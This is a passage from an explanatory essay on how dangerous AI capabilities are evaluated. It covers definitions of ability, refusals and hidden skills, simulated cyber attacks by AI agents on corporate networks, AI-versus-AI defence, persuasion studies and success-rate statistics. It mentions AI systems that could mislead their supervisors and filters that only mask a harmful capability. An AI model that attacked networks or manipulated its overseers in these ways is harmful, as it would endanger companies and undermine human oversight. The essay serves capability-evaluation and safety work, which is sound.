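The condition about trying is less useful when the instructions give the agent only part of the solution. Suppose they contain the administrator's password, but the agent still has to find the central server, log in and locate the file. If the engineers move the server, the agent searches for it, so it passes the test for trying, and it also succeeds at the task. Harding and Sharadin suggest that their definition excludes conditions rigged in the model's favour, but it excludes these only if the developer has specified that the agent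 must get in without being given a password.

An evaluator can measure how much the help contributed to such a success rather than argue about whether it is genuine. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this for models that handle images as well as text. It breaks a task into parts and compares a model's success on one part when the results of the earlier parts are correct, absent or deliberately wrong. The developer could likewise run the test with the right password, no password and a false one. Success with the right password shows that the agent can manage the steps after the login, which matters if intruders can buy passwords. The runs with a false password show whether the agent recovers from bad information.

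### Counting attempts

To apply the definition, Harding and Sharadin propose that evaluators generate many test items, run them under several sets of background conditions, and discard every output that fails the test for trying. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining items under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

Suppose the logs show that in four of its seven failed runs, the agent read the instructions and declined to go on. Discarding those four leaves three successes in six attempts, so the success rate rises from 30 to 50 per cent. The 30 per cent rate measures how often the agent reaches the file when asked, and the 50 per cent rate measures how often it does so when it tries. Harding and Sharadin recommend also reporting how often a model tries, since people who deploy the model will care about that.

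If an evaluator can discard a clumsy failure after deciding that the agent "wasn't really trying", she can raise the success rate as high as she likes, so Harding and Sharadin want her to fix the test for trying in advance. They also warn against claims about a model that tries on only a narrow range of items. A model that never tries would satisfy a plain "if it tries, it succeeds" without ever succeeding. So the condition has to be about what would happen if the model tried, and refusals are not evidence of that.

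Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the behavioural test has limits. It cannot separate two capabilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so evaluators have almost nothing irrelevant to vary. Sometimes they may have to examine the computation inside the model. Harding and Sharadin developed the test for models that answer a question with text, and they leave open what the best test would be for systems built around such models. An agent that takes hundreds of steps will hardly ever produce the same output twice, even if nothing in the test changes. Evaluators would have to compare its behaviour at a coarser level, for example by checking whether it still looks for passwords after they rename the fictitious employees.

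### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

Both the orthodox view and Harding and Sharadin's definition require only that there is some suitable set of conditions in which the agent succeeds. So, as with the notebook, success in one good setup can show that an agent has a capability, however many times it failed in other setups.

A run can fail because the agent lacks the skill, because it holds back, or because the test is faulty. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation that doesn't establish the cause, because ambiguous wording or a program that misreads the answer can also produce a failure. Harding and Sharadin mention that GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between two versions, when it had only started formatting its code differently.

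Training can also hide a skill from tests. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) studied models that had learned one task and were then trained on another. The further training often left the original skill in place under a thin "wrapper". When the researchers removed the wrapper, or trained the model to forget it, the model did well on the original task again. A test given right after the training on the second task would have recorded an inability that a little more training could reverse.

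The transcript of a run can help distinguish these explanations. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined tests that models already pass so often that scores no longer separate them, and found evidence of the models' relative capability in the transcripts. In some subjects, the useful evidence was in the models' reasoning and tool use but not in their messages. The invented agent would score zero both for a run that ends one command short of the file and for a run that ends with a refusal, but only the first is evidence that more attempts might succeed.

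Success is better evidence than failure, but it isn't conclusive either. The philosopher Anthony Kenny imagined a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once and could never repeat it. Mandelkern describes how such cases bring two natural ideas into conflict. One is that doing something shows that you are able to do it, and the other is that being able to do something means having it under your control. A fluke meets the first standard but not the second. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, tries to keep what is right in both ideas by distinguishing between times. After the lucky throw, the player can truthfully say that he was able to hit the bullseye on that throw. Before it, he couldn't truthfully say this, because nothing he could do would have settled where the dart landed.

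Boylan's other example is a player who never misses the board but can't aim within it. If someone divides the board into a million numbered regions, the dart is sure to land in one of them, yet there is no region that the player can hit. An evaluator who reports that an agent can get into machine 14 only after noticing that it did makes the mistake of choosing the target after seeing the result. A report that the agent "was able to" reach a file can also mislead, because readers may take a record of one event for a claim about what the agent could do again. Boylan and Schultheis, in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, point out that "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" can mean that he did lift it.

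How reliably a model must succeed to count as capable depends on what is at stake. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) divides tasks by a model's probability of solving them. Below a threshold close to zero, success is practically impossible. Above a second threshold, set high enough to exclude lucky guesses, the model can solve the task reliably. For dangerous capabilities, however, the tasks between the thresholds may matter most. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of breaking into any given company cannot do so reliably, but if someone sets it on a hundred companies and its chances at each are independent, it has about a 63 per cent chance of breaking into at least one. Harding and Sharadin allow for this, noting that with some harmful capabilities people may be concerned if the model does the harmful thing in even one situation.

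### Where the model ends and its conditions begin

The notebook either gave the invented agent a new capability or revealed an old one, depending on whether the claim is about the model or the agent. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, the mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. Everything else is a background condition, including the program that cuts text into tokens, the rule for choosing the next token from the scores, the hidden instructions that a company adds, and the filters on inputs and outputs. On their definition, the notebook is also a background condition, like better light in Kevin's room, and the model could have reached the file all along. If the claim is about the agent, the engineers built a new agent that can do something the old one couldn't.

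Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary between a model and its conditions as largely a matter of convention. Under their rule, a feature belongs to the model if it stays fixed in every evaluation and to the conditions if it varies. They add that when the scaffold becomes complex enough, it makes sense to count the model and scaffold together as a new model. Carro and colleagues base their distinction between an evaluated system and its operating conditions on this work. The invented developer could follow the rule by treating the scaffold as part of the agent if customers can't change it, and as a condition if they can.

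Harding and Sharadin's convention treats a model that has had further training as strictly a different model, but they still take its success as indirect evidence about the original if the extra training was very small compared with the original training. With enough extra training, evaluators would be teaching the model the skill rather than uncovering one it already had, and there is no sharp line between the two.

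What a safeguard achieves also depends on where the boundary of the tested system is drawn. If a filter blocks every harmful output a model would produce, the model and filter together cannot do the harmful thing, but the model alone still can, just as a glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile. Philosophers say that the packing "masks" the fragility. The claims about the pair and about the model alone support different decisions. A developer that offers the model only through its own website can rely on the claim about the pair for as long as the filter works. If thieves copy the model, they get it without the filter, so the claim about the model alone applies.

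Comparisons between models also depend on the boundary. Giving two models the same prompt may be unfair, because a prompt that suits one may hamper the other, just as dim light may bother Kevin more than a colleague with better eyesight. Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models, each under the conditions that suit it best, provided each is trying to do the task.

### Objections to defining ability by trying

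Conditional analyses of ability have a long record of counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* describes the simplest version, on which a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried, and gives counterexamples in both directions.

Keith Lehrer describes a man with a pathological horror of small red sweets. He would succeed in taking one from a bowl if he tried, but he is incapable of trying, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one. Harding and Sharadin see that this is a problem for their own definition, on which a model can do something if it would succeed when it tried. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin think that this training mostly changes how often a model tries, not whether it would succeed. But if the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try, one would want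 to say that it had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

Harding and Sharadin's reply borrows from *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016). On that account, John can swim across the river if some action is practically available to him such that, if he tries to do it, he swims across. The man with the horror of red sweets has no such action available. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model produces an output that counts as doing the action. Availability then comes in degrees, and somebody has to decide which probabilities are small enough to ignore.

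The repair also needs these degrees to handle cases like the robber in front of the safe. Some code would open the door if he typed it, so without a restriction on what is available to him, he would count as able to open it. If availability is measured by probability, the right code is available to him only to the degree that he is likely to guess it.

Christopher Peacocke proposes keeping the simple conditional and adding that the possibility of trying must be "close", meaning that nobody could reasonably rely on its not happening. The encyclopedia's objection is that the man's horror of red sweets might be a passing mood. While the mood lasts, he still can't take one, even though he could easily have been in a different mood. The proposal may therefore fail as a theory of ability, but it has some merit as a rule for safety testing. If a slightly different request might get the model to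 try, the developer shouldn't rely on its refusals, however one describes the model's condition while it refuses.

The opposite kind of counterexample is a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have holed it if she tried, yet she surely had the ability. The usual reply distinguishes a general ability, which a tennis player keeps when she is miles from a court, from a specific ability to do something here and now. The golfer has the general ability to sink such putts but lacked the specific ability on this occasion. Harding and Sharadin's definition concerns general abilities and requires only reliable success, so a golfer who misses one putt, or an AI agent that fails a few runs, can still meet it.

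The word "try" may also not belong in a theory about computer programs. The encyclopedia reserves "ability" for agents in the philosophical sense, which may not include language models. Mandelkern (2024), in the seminar notes *Ability vs. control*, considers replacing trying with suitable test conditions but asks whether the resulting theory would still predict enough. Santorio (2025), in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, does not rely on agency. On this account, saying that something is able to do X presupposes, roughly, that some state of it is causally sufficient for X. Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test also avoids the problem, since an evaluator can apply it without deciding whether the model is an agent.

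Kearl and Wallace raise a more general objection to conditional theories, which explain complex abilities by what happens when someone performs a simpler action. These theories take for granted the ability to perform the simplest actions, so Kearl and Wallace think that probably no theory of this kind will explain what ability ultimately is. But they accept that an account of when ability claims are true may take some abilities for granted. An evaluator can do the same, because an agent's simplest actions are the commands it sends, and the logs record whether it can send them.

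## Building a test: goals, environments, opponents and scoring

To test whether an agent can bring about a feared outcome, evaluators build an environment. Before the test begins, they set the start state, the actions the agent may take, the goal, and the scorer, which is the program or person that checks whether the agent reached the goal. They also decide whether anyone will work against the agent.

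### From a feared outcome to an environment

The hypothetical developer starts its agent with one ordinary employee's account. A success is therefore evidence of what an intruder could do with such an account, but not of whether the agent could get one. An agent that starts outside the network has to break in first, and if it fails, the run doesn't show what it could have done inside. A developer that wants to test both abilities needs runs from both starting points.

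Every run also has to begin from the same state. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model using progress that another model had already made on a target. RAND treats this as a warning to companies that only partly repair their systems after an attack. In a comparison of two models, the second would wrongly get credit for the first one's work, so engineers have to reset the network between runs.

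An agent's permitted actions depend on its tools, its time and computation budget, and whether it can reach the internet. AISI blocked internet access throughout its hardest simulation, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Blocking access helps keep an attack inside the test, but it also removes resources that a real intruder would have.

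"Taking over a company" is too vague a goal for a program to check, so the invented developer tests whether the agent can read a restricted file instead. Many security tests use a similar format called capture the flag, in which the agent has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The engineers could put a long random string in the file and have the scorer check whether the agent submits it. Guessing the string is practically impossible, so a correct answer shows that the agent obtained it, though not how. If an engineer had left a copy of the file in a folder open to all employees, the agent could find the string there and the scorer would still record a takeover, so somebody has to read the logs of successful runs as well as failed ones.

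AISI began with public capture-the-flag challenges and later built its own cyber ranges. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the public challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. A larger range also needs rules that determine when each step becomes possible. The security company Irregular uses attack trees for this in its test *CyScenarioBench*. An attack tree diagrams the preconditions and dependencies of each step in an operation, much like the part of a game's description that determines which state follows which action.

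Outside researchers can rarely repeat such tests because they have no access to the networks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from Fudan University, offers an open alternative with eight ranges containing 156 internal machines, plus 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. A program verifies the results. The Fudan researchers tested six AI systems with matching prompts and budgets.

### "The Last Ones"

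AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps that ends in full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent learns only whether it has completed the whole task, while the evaluators also count the steps it completes.

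In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, came second with an average of 16 steps and never finished the attack.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, though both rates are rough because they come from only ten attempts each.

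In July, AISI added models whose parameters anyone can download. The strongest, GLM-5.2, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

### Scoring the final goal or the steps

If the scorer counts only completed attacks, Claude Opus 4.6 gets zero, the same as a model that never completes a step. Counting steps separates the two and can reveal progress long before any model finishes an attack. That could warn a developer before its next model reaches the goal.

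An average number of steps can be misleading too. If a finished attack counts as 32 steps, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 96 of its roughly 220 steps in three successful runs. Its seven failed runs then averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 averaged overall. The average of 22 across all ten runs describes neither group well, because most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three successful runs.

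A simple model shows how step counts and completions can come apart. Suppose an agent completes each step with probability p and the first failure ends the run. Then:

> Chance of finishing = p³²
>
> Average number of steps = p + p² + … + p³²

With p = 0.95, the agent averages about 15 steps and finishes 19 per cent of its runs. With p = 0.98, it averages about 23 steps and finishes 52 per cent. This small improvement at each step raises the average number of steps by about half but makes a complete takeover almost three times as likely.

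Real steps differ in difficulty, and an agent can often retry them. In this model, an agent that averages 16 steps would finish about one run in five, but Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten. That could be bad luck, since the chance of ten unfinished runs would be about 10 per cent, but some of the later steps may also be much harder than the earlier ones. If so, "halfway through the steps" would poorly describe how close Opus 4.6 came to finishing.

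Step counts also don't show why an agent stopped. AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks the security skill for a particular step or because it cannot sustain a long plan. An early obstacle can also keep an agent from reaching later steps that test different skills. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed to finish it, but AISI notes that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so the failure does not necessarily show that it is bad at attacking operational technology. The newer checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Evaluators could test the later sections separately by starting some runs beyond the obstacle.

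Testing the steps one by one avoids that problem but creates another. Irregular finds that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to carry them out in sequence or recover from their own errors. It concludes that single-task tests underestimate the operational risk. However, tests that miss these failures should, if anything, overestimate the risk.

A list of steps also reflects the route its designers had in mind. An agent that finds a shortcut may skip half the steps and still take over the network, so the scorer must check the final goal separately. If the designers built no route into the environment, there may be no obvious list of steps to score.

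### Networks with no planted route

If engineers plant a way into a network, they know that at least one winning strategy exists, so when an agent fails, they can conclude that it missed something. Without a planted route, the agent may have failed because there was nothing to find.

AISI's hardest range, "Zero Energy", is of this second kind. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberate way in. The agent has to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. Sol's failures alone could not have shown whether the network was secure or the model was too weak, but the other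 models' successes show that a way in existed.

The run counts also depended on a scoring decision. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth run short, according to Mathur. AISI excluded that run, which is reasonable because the model did not cause the fault. Excluding it would have been harder to justify if the agent's own actions had crashed the network.

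Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a configuration error gave the models a starting point AISI had not intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside, although they still had no login credentials. The result is therefore evidence about an intruder who is already inside the network. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting points separately in the next version.

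Irregular uses a similar design in its FrontierCyber tests, which set a verifiable objective on ordinary commercial software and hardware without planting a flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on the easy challenges rose from 14 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. Here too, a failure can mean either that the model missed a flaw or that the product had none within reach.

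### Whether anyone defends the network

According to AISI, the range "The Last Ones" has no active defenders or defensive tools, and it does not penalize an agent for actions that would set off a security alert. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once someone has given it access. AISI cannot say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

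In the notation used earlier, P(σ, τ) is the probability that the agent succeeds with strategy σ when the defenders follow strategy τ. On "The Last Ones", τ is to do nothing. The 3 successes in 10 give a rough estimate of P only for that τ, and a developer cannot correct for the missing defenders by subtracting a few percentage points. An alert that would otherwise bring security staff to the machine within minutes has no consequences in the test, so the agent has no reason to be discreet. Its logs may be full of conspicuous actions even if it could avoid them. A developer could count those actions to find how often staff would have noticed the agent in this test, but not how often they would notice it if alerts had consequences.

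"Zero Energy" adds some resistance. Help Net Security reports that its machines have automated protection, but there is no security team, and neither people nor AI systems respond to an intrusion. It also has no real users. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped to review the network's security design, said that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he says that they also provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But many companies don't have such a team either, and Haigh added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The missing defenders are therefore a weaker objection when the question is whether the models endanger ordinary businesses.

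### Static, scripted and adaptive opponents

A static opponent does not respond to the agent. A scripted opponent follows a fixed rule, such as locking an account after a certain number of alerts. An adaptive opponent observes the agent and chooses how to respond.

Suppose the agent on the invented network can follow a fast plan that sets off many alerts or a slow plan that sets off few. The figures below, also invented, are its chances of reaching the restricted file.

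| Agent's plan | Nobody defends | A rule locks accounts that set off many alerts | Staff ignore alerts and search for quiet intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Slow | 40% | 40% | 5% |

If the developer tests each defence separately and the agent finds its best plan every time, the agent succeeds in 90, 40 and 60 per cent of runs. It appears to be a serious threat to all three companies, which is true as long as their defences stay fixed.

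Now suppose one company can use either response and chooses after seeing how the agent behaves. Its staff lock the accounts of a fast intruder and search for a slow one. The agent's chance of success falls to zero with the fast plan and to 5 per cent with the slow one. The agent has a good plan against each defence alone, but no single plan that works against all of them. Coalition Logic makes this distinction explicit through the order of "there is" and "for every".

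The agent's chance of success also depends on when the defenders choose their response. If they must commit to one before the attack, the agent can choose its plan at random, taking the fast plan about 37 per cent of the time, and have about a 25 per cent chance of success whichever response they chose. The description "the agent was tested against defenders" would fit any of these numbers.

An agent may also discover a scripted opponent's rule and plan around it. Whether this makes the test worthless depends on what the test is meant to show. Beating one alarm rule is little evidence that the agent could beat security staff, who can think of new responses. But if thousands of companies use the same alarm system with its default settings, the developer should worry about an agent that can beat that rule.

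### Agents defending against agents

RAND recommends that tests of offensive ability include active defenders. Hiring security staff for hundreds of runs would be expensive, so some researchers use a second AI agent as the defender. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent on the same networks with and without a defending agent. The defender could make the machines more secure, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack.

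The attacker captured every flag on two simulated networks, of 6 and 30 machines, when there was no defender, and none against the most effective defence. In a military exercise, it went from taking all 16 machines to none. On a business network, the defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45 per cent and slowed the attacker by a factor of three.

The researchers then replaced the leading model defending the networks with a smaller one. On several networks the smaller model did just as well. On the business network it noticed the attacker ten times faster, but it failed to replace the compromised passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as it did with no defender. The attacker's measured success on that network therefore depended heavily on which model was defending it.

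An attacker may score zero against such a defender for two different reasons. If the defender fixed the weaknesses before the attacker reached them, perhaps no strategy could have worked, even for a much better attacker. If the defender noticed the attacker and shut it out, a more careful plan might have worked. Evaluators need both agents' logs to tell these cases apart.

According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, another advantage of defending agents is that they improve along with the attackers, which keeps the test hard, whereas fixed tests become too easy as models improve. This is useful for comparing models of the same generation but less useful for measuring danger over time, because an attacker that has become far more capable can get the same score as its predecessor if the defender has improved equally. Real companies may still be using last year's defences, or none, so evaluators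 would have to keep some opponents fixed to track the danger to them. The findings also call for some caution because the researchers are affiliated with organisations including Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES, companies with a commercial interest in the agents and exercises tested.

### When the opponents are people

An AI system that could change minds more effectively than any human might help to swing an election or mislead the people who supervise it. In a test of this ability, the environment is a person, who can object, lose interest or change the subject. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 participants. It analyses 18,978 conversations in which an AI system or a human tried to persuade a participant, or an AI system chatted with a participant about something neutral.

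In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. A program then randomly assigned them to one of these text conversations, without telling them whether they were writing to a human. The conversations had at most ten turns, and those about policy typically lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards the participants rated the proposal again, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference from the group that had the neutral chat.

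The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, "selected" workers who had performed best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

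| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then tried to strengthen the human opponents. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters trailed the AI systems in their own experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it, but their own persuasiveness did not rise by a statistically significant amount. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasiveness higher than the AI's.

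Changing the permitted actions had a much larger effect than coaching. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across all groups the number of claims strongly predicted how far people shifted, even if some of the claims were false. The AI's advantage over experts therefore depends on being able to write long messages quickly. Chat programs usually allow this, so the unrestricted result is more relevant to them, but it may not carry over to a spoken debate with equal speaking time.

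In the fourth experiment, the goal was an action, a donation to the charity Save the Children. After talking to an AI or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The results also depended on when the researchers measured them. In September 2026 they contacted the participants again. Among those who re-rated the policy proposals, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. The first measurement is relevant if the feared outcome is a decision made the same day, but the later one gives much less cause for alarm about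 a single conversation causing a lasting change in public opinion.

The study compared the human experts with the AI but never had them argue against it. Many participants had several conversations, but each conversation had only one persuader, so no debater could point out the AI's false claims or answer its arguments as it made them. The participants could disagree, but they had volunteered for a paid online study and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Voters in an election usually hear from both sides, and a supervisor who suspects an AI system of manipulation may ask a colleague for advice. To test those situations, evaluators would have to let a second persuader argue the other side to the same person and give that person a reason to resist.

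## Estimating success rates and task length from a few runs

An agent that succeeds in three of ten runs may have a true success rate well above or below 30 per cent. A rate of 10 per cent or 60 per cent could produce the same score by chance. Before the developer in the invented example can say anything about real companies, it has to work out which rates are compatible with its ten runs on the simulated network.

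### Three successes in ten, and none in ten

Suppose each run succeeds with the same probability p and no run affects another. The probability of exactly k successes in n runs is then:

> P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs succeed. Evaluators can use the formula to calculate an exact 95 per cent confidence interval for p. Its lower end, about 7 per cent, is the success rate at which three or more successes in ten runs would have a probability of 2.5 per cent. Its upper end, about 65 per cent, is the rate at which three or fewer would have that probability. If evaluators computed intervals this way for many tests, at least 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

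Thirty successes in a hundred runs would give an interval from about 21 to 40 per cent, so ten times as many runs make the interval about a third as wide. Comparisons between two small samples are even less certain. One checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and another finished it in six of ten, but if both had a true rate of 45 per cent, a gap at least that large would arise about a quarter of the time.

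When no run succeeds, only the upper end matters. The evaluator looks for the rate at which n failures in a row would have a probability of 5 per cent:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For ten runs the solution is about 26 per cent, so an agent with a one-in-four chance of breaking into the network on each attempt could still fail all ten. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is about −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

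| Runs, all failures | Exact upper limit (95%, one-sided) | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

To put an upper limit of 1 per cent on an agent's success rate, a developer needs about 300 runs with no successes. One success in those runs would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With a 5 per cent chance per attempt, 60 attempts give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

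This is the same equation as the one for a test with no successes. Sixty failed test runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 5 per cent, and at that rate an attacker with 60 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. To show with the same confidence that the attacker's overall chance is below 5 per cent, the developer would need about 58 times as many failed test runs as the attacker has attempts, or about 3,500 runs for 60 attempts.

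The attempts may not be independent, though. Suppose one company in twenty has a particular flaw, and the agent always gets in where the flaw exists and never where it doesn't. Its chance of getting into a randomly chosen company is 5 per cent, whether it tries once or 60 times. If it tries 60 unrelated companies once each, its chance of getting into at least one is about 95 per cent. But if all 60 use the same software, so that either all of them have the flaw or none do, that chance falls back to 5 per cent.

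Memory can help an attacker. If one of twenty passwords opens a server, an agent that guesses at random and forgets its guesses has a 64 per cent chance of success within twenty attempts, while an agent that records its guesses and never repeats one is certain to succeed. Defenders may also learn from failed attempts and block access, so neither figure applies to a company that monitors its logs.

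Real results fall between complete independence and complete dependence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, five attempts at each task would have solved 97 per cent of the tasks. In fact, further attempts could solve few of the tasks on which the agent always failed. They might solve some, because METR now makes only six runs per task, and six failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 39 per cent on any one task.

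### Rates too low to observe

Early agents failed most dangerous-capability tasks on every attempt, and evaluators wanted to know whether their chance of success was one in a hundred or one in a billion. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed two methods to estimate that chance.

The milestone method divides a task into stages. Evaluators start the agent at the beginning of each stage, with all earlier stages already complete, measure its success rate on that stage, and multiply the rates:

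> P(whole task) ≈ P(stage 1) × P(stage 2) × … × P(last stage)

If an agent passes each of five stages 40 per cent of the time, multiplying the rates gives about a 1 per cent chance of completing the whole task. Ten runs per stage, or 50 in total, would probably include some successes at every stage, but 50 runs of the whole task would have about a 60 per cent chance of including none.

The product of the stage success rates is correct only if every successful attempt passes through all the stages and the prepared starting points resemble the states the agent would reach by itself. If the agent can find a route around stage 3, the product omits that route and the estimate is too low. An agent that starts stage 4 on a network with somebody else's files and notes may do worse than it would with its own, or better if its own would have been disorganized.

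In the other method, expert best-of-N, the agent proposes N actions at a difficult step and a human expert picks the most promising one. The evaluators count this choice as help. Picking one of eight actions gives the agent at most three bits of information, since 2³ = 8. If the agent finishes after five such choices, the expert has given it up to 15 bits, and the agent's estimated chance of finishing alone is 1 in 2¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768.

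That estimate treats the chosen action as the only one of the eight that would have worked. If four of the eight would have worked at each step, the agent would have made a good choice half the time, and its chance of succeeding at all five steps would be 1 in 32. The method would then underestimate that chance by a factor of about a thousand.

Axel Højmark and colleagues tested both methods the same year, in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, by comparing the estimates with agents' actual success rates. Both methods gave less variable results than counting whole successes. But the milestone method underestimated the success rate on many realistic tasks, and expert best-of-N underestimated it on all of them, by a larger margin. Underestimates are worse than overestimates when the goal is to set an upper limit on danger.

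The problem has also changed since 2024, because leading agents now complete the kinds of tasks that earlier agents always failed. AISI's published results on "The Last Ones" therefore give both the number of completed attacks and the average number of steps, without multiplying any figures together. METR avoids relying on a single impossible task by testing an agent on many tasks, from very easy to very hard, and finding where it starts to fail.

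### METR's time horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the 50 per cent time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an agent completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

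METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agent, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.

METR then runs the agent on every task and a program scores each run as a success or a failure. There were about eight runs per task in the method as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it, against six now. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success p(t) on a task that takes a human time t:

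> ln[p(t) / (1 − p(t))] = α − β × log₂(t)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A larger α means a more capable agent, and β says how much the log odds fall each time the task becomes twice as long. At the 50 per cent point the odds are even, so the left-hand side is zero:

> t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

At the 80 per cent point the odds are four to one. Since ln 4 is about 1.39, this point lies lower:

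> t₈₀ = t₅₀ × 2^(−1.39/β)

If a hypothetical agent has a 50 per cent horizon of five hours and β = 0.6, its 80 per cent horizon is about one hour, and the curve predicts a 35 per cent success rate on a ten-hour task.

The same curve gives a time horizon for any success rate. Someone worried about an attacker with 60 attempts might prefer the 5 per cent horizon, which for this agent would be about 150 hours. METR has hardly any tasks of that length, so the figure would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

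### The limits of the task suite

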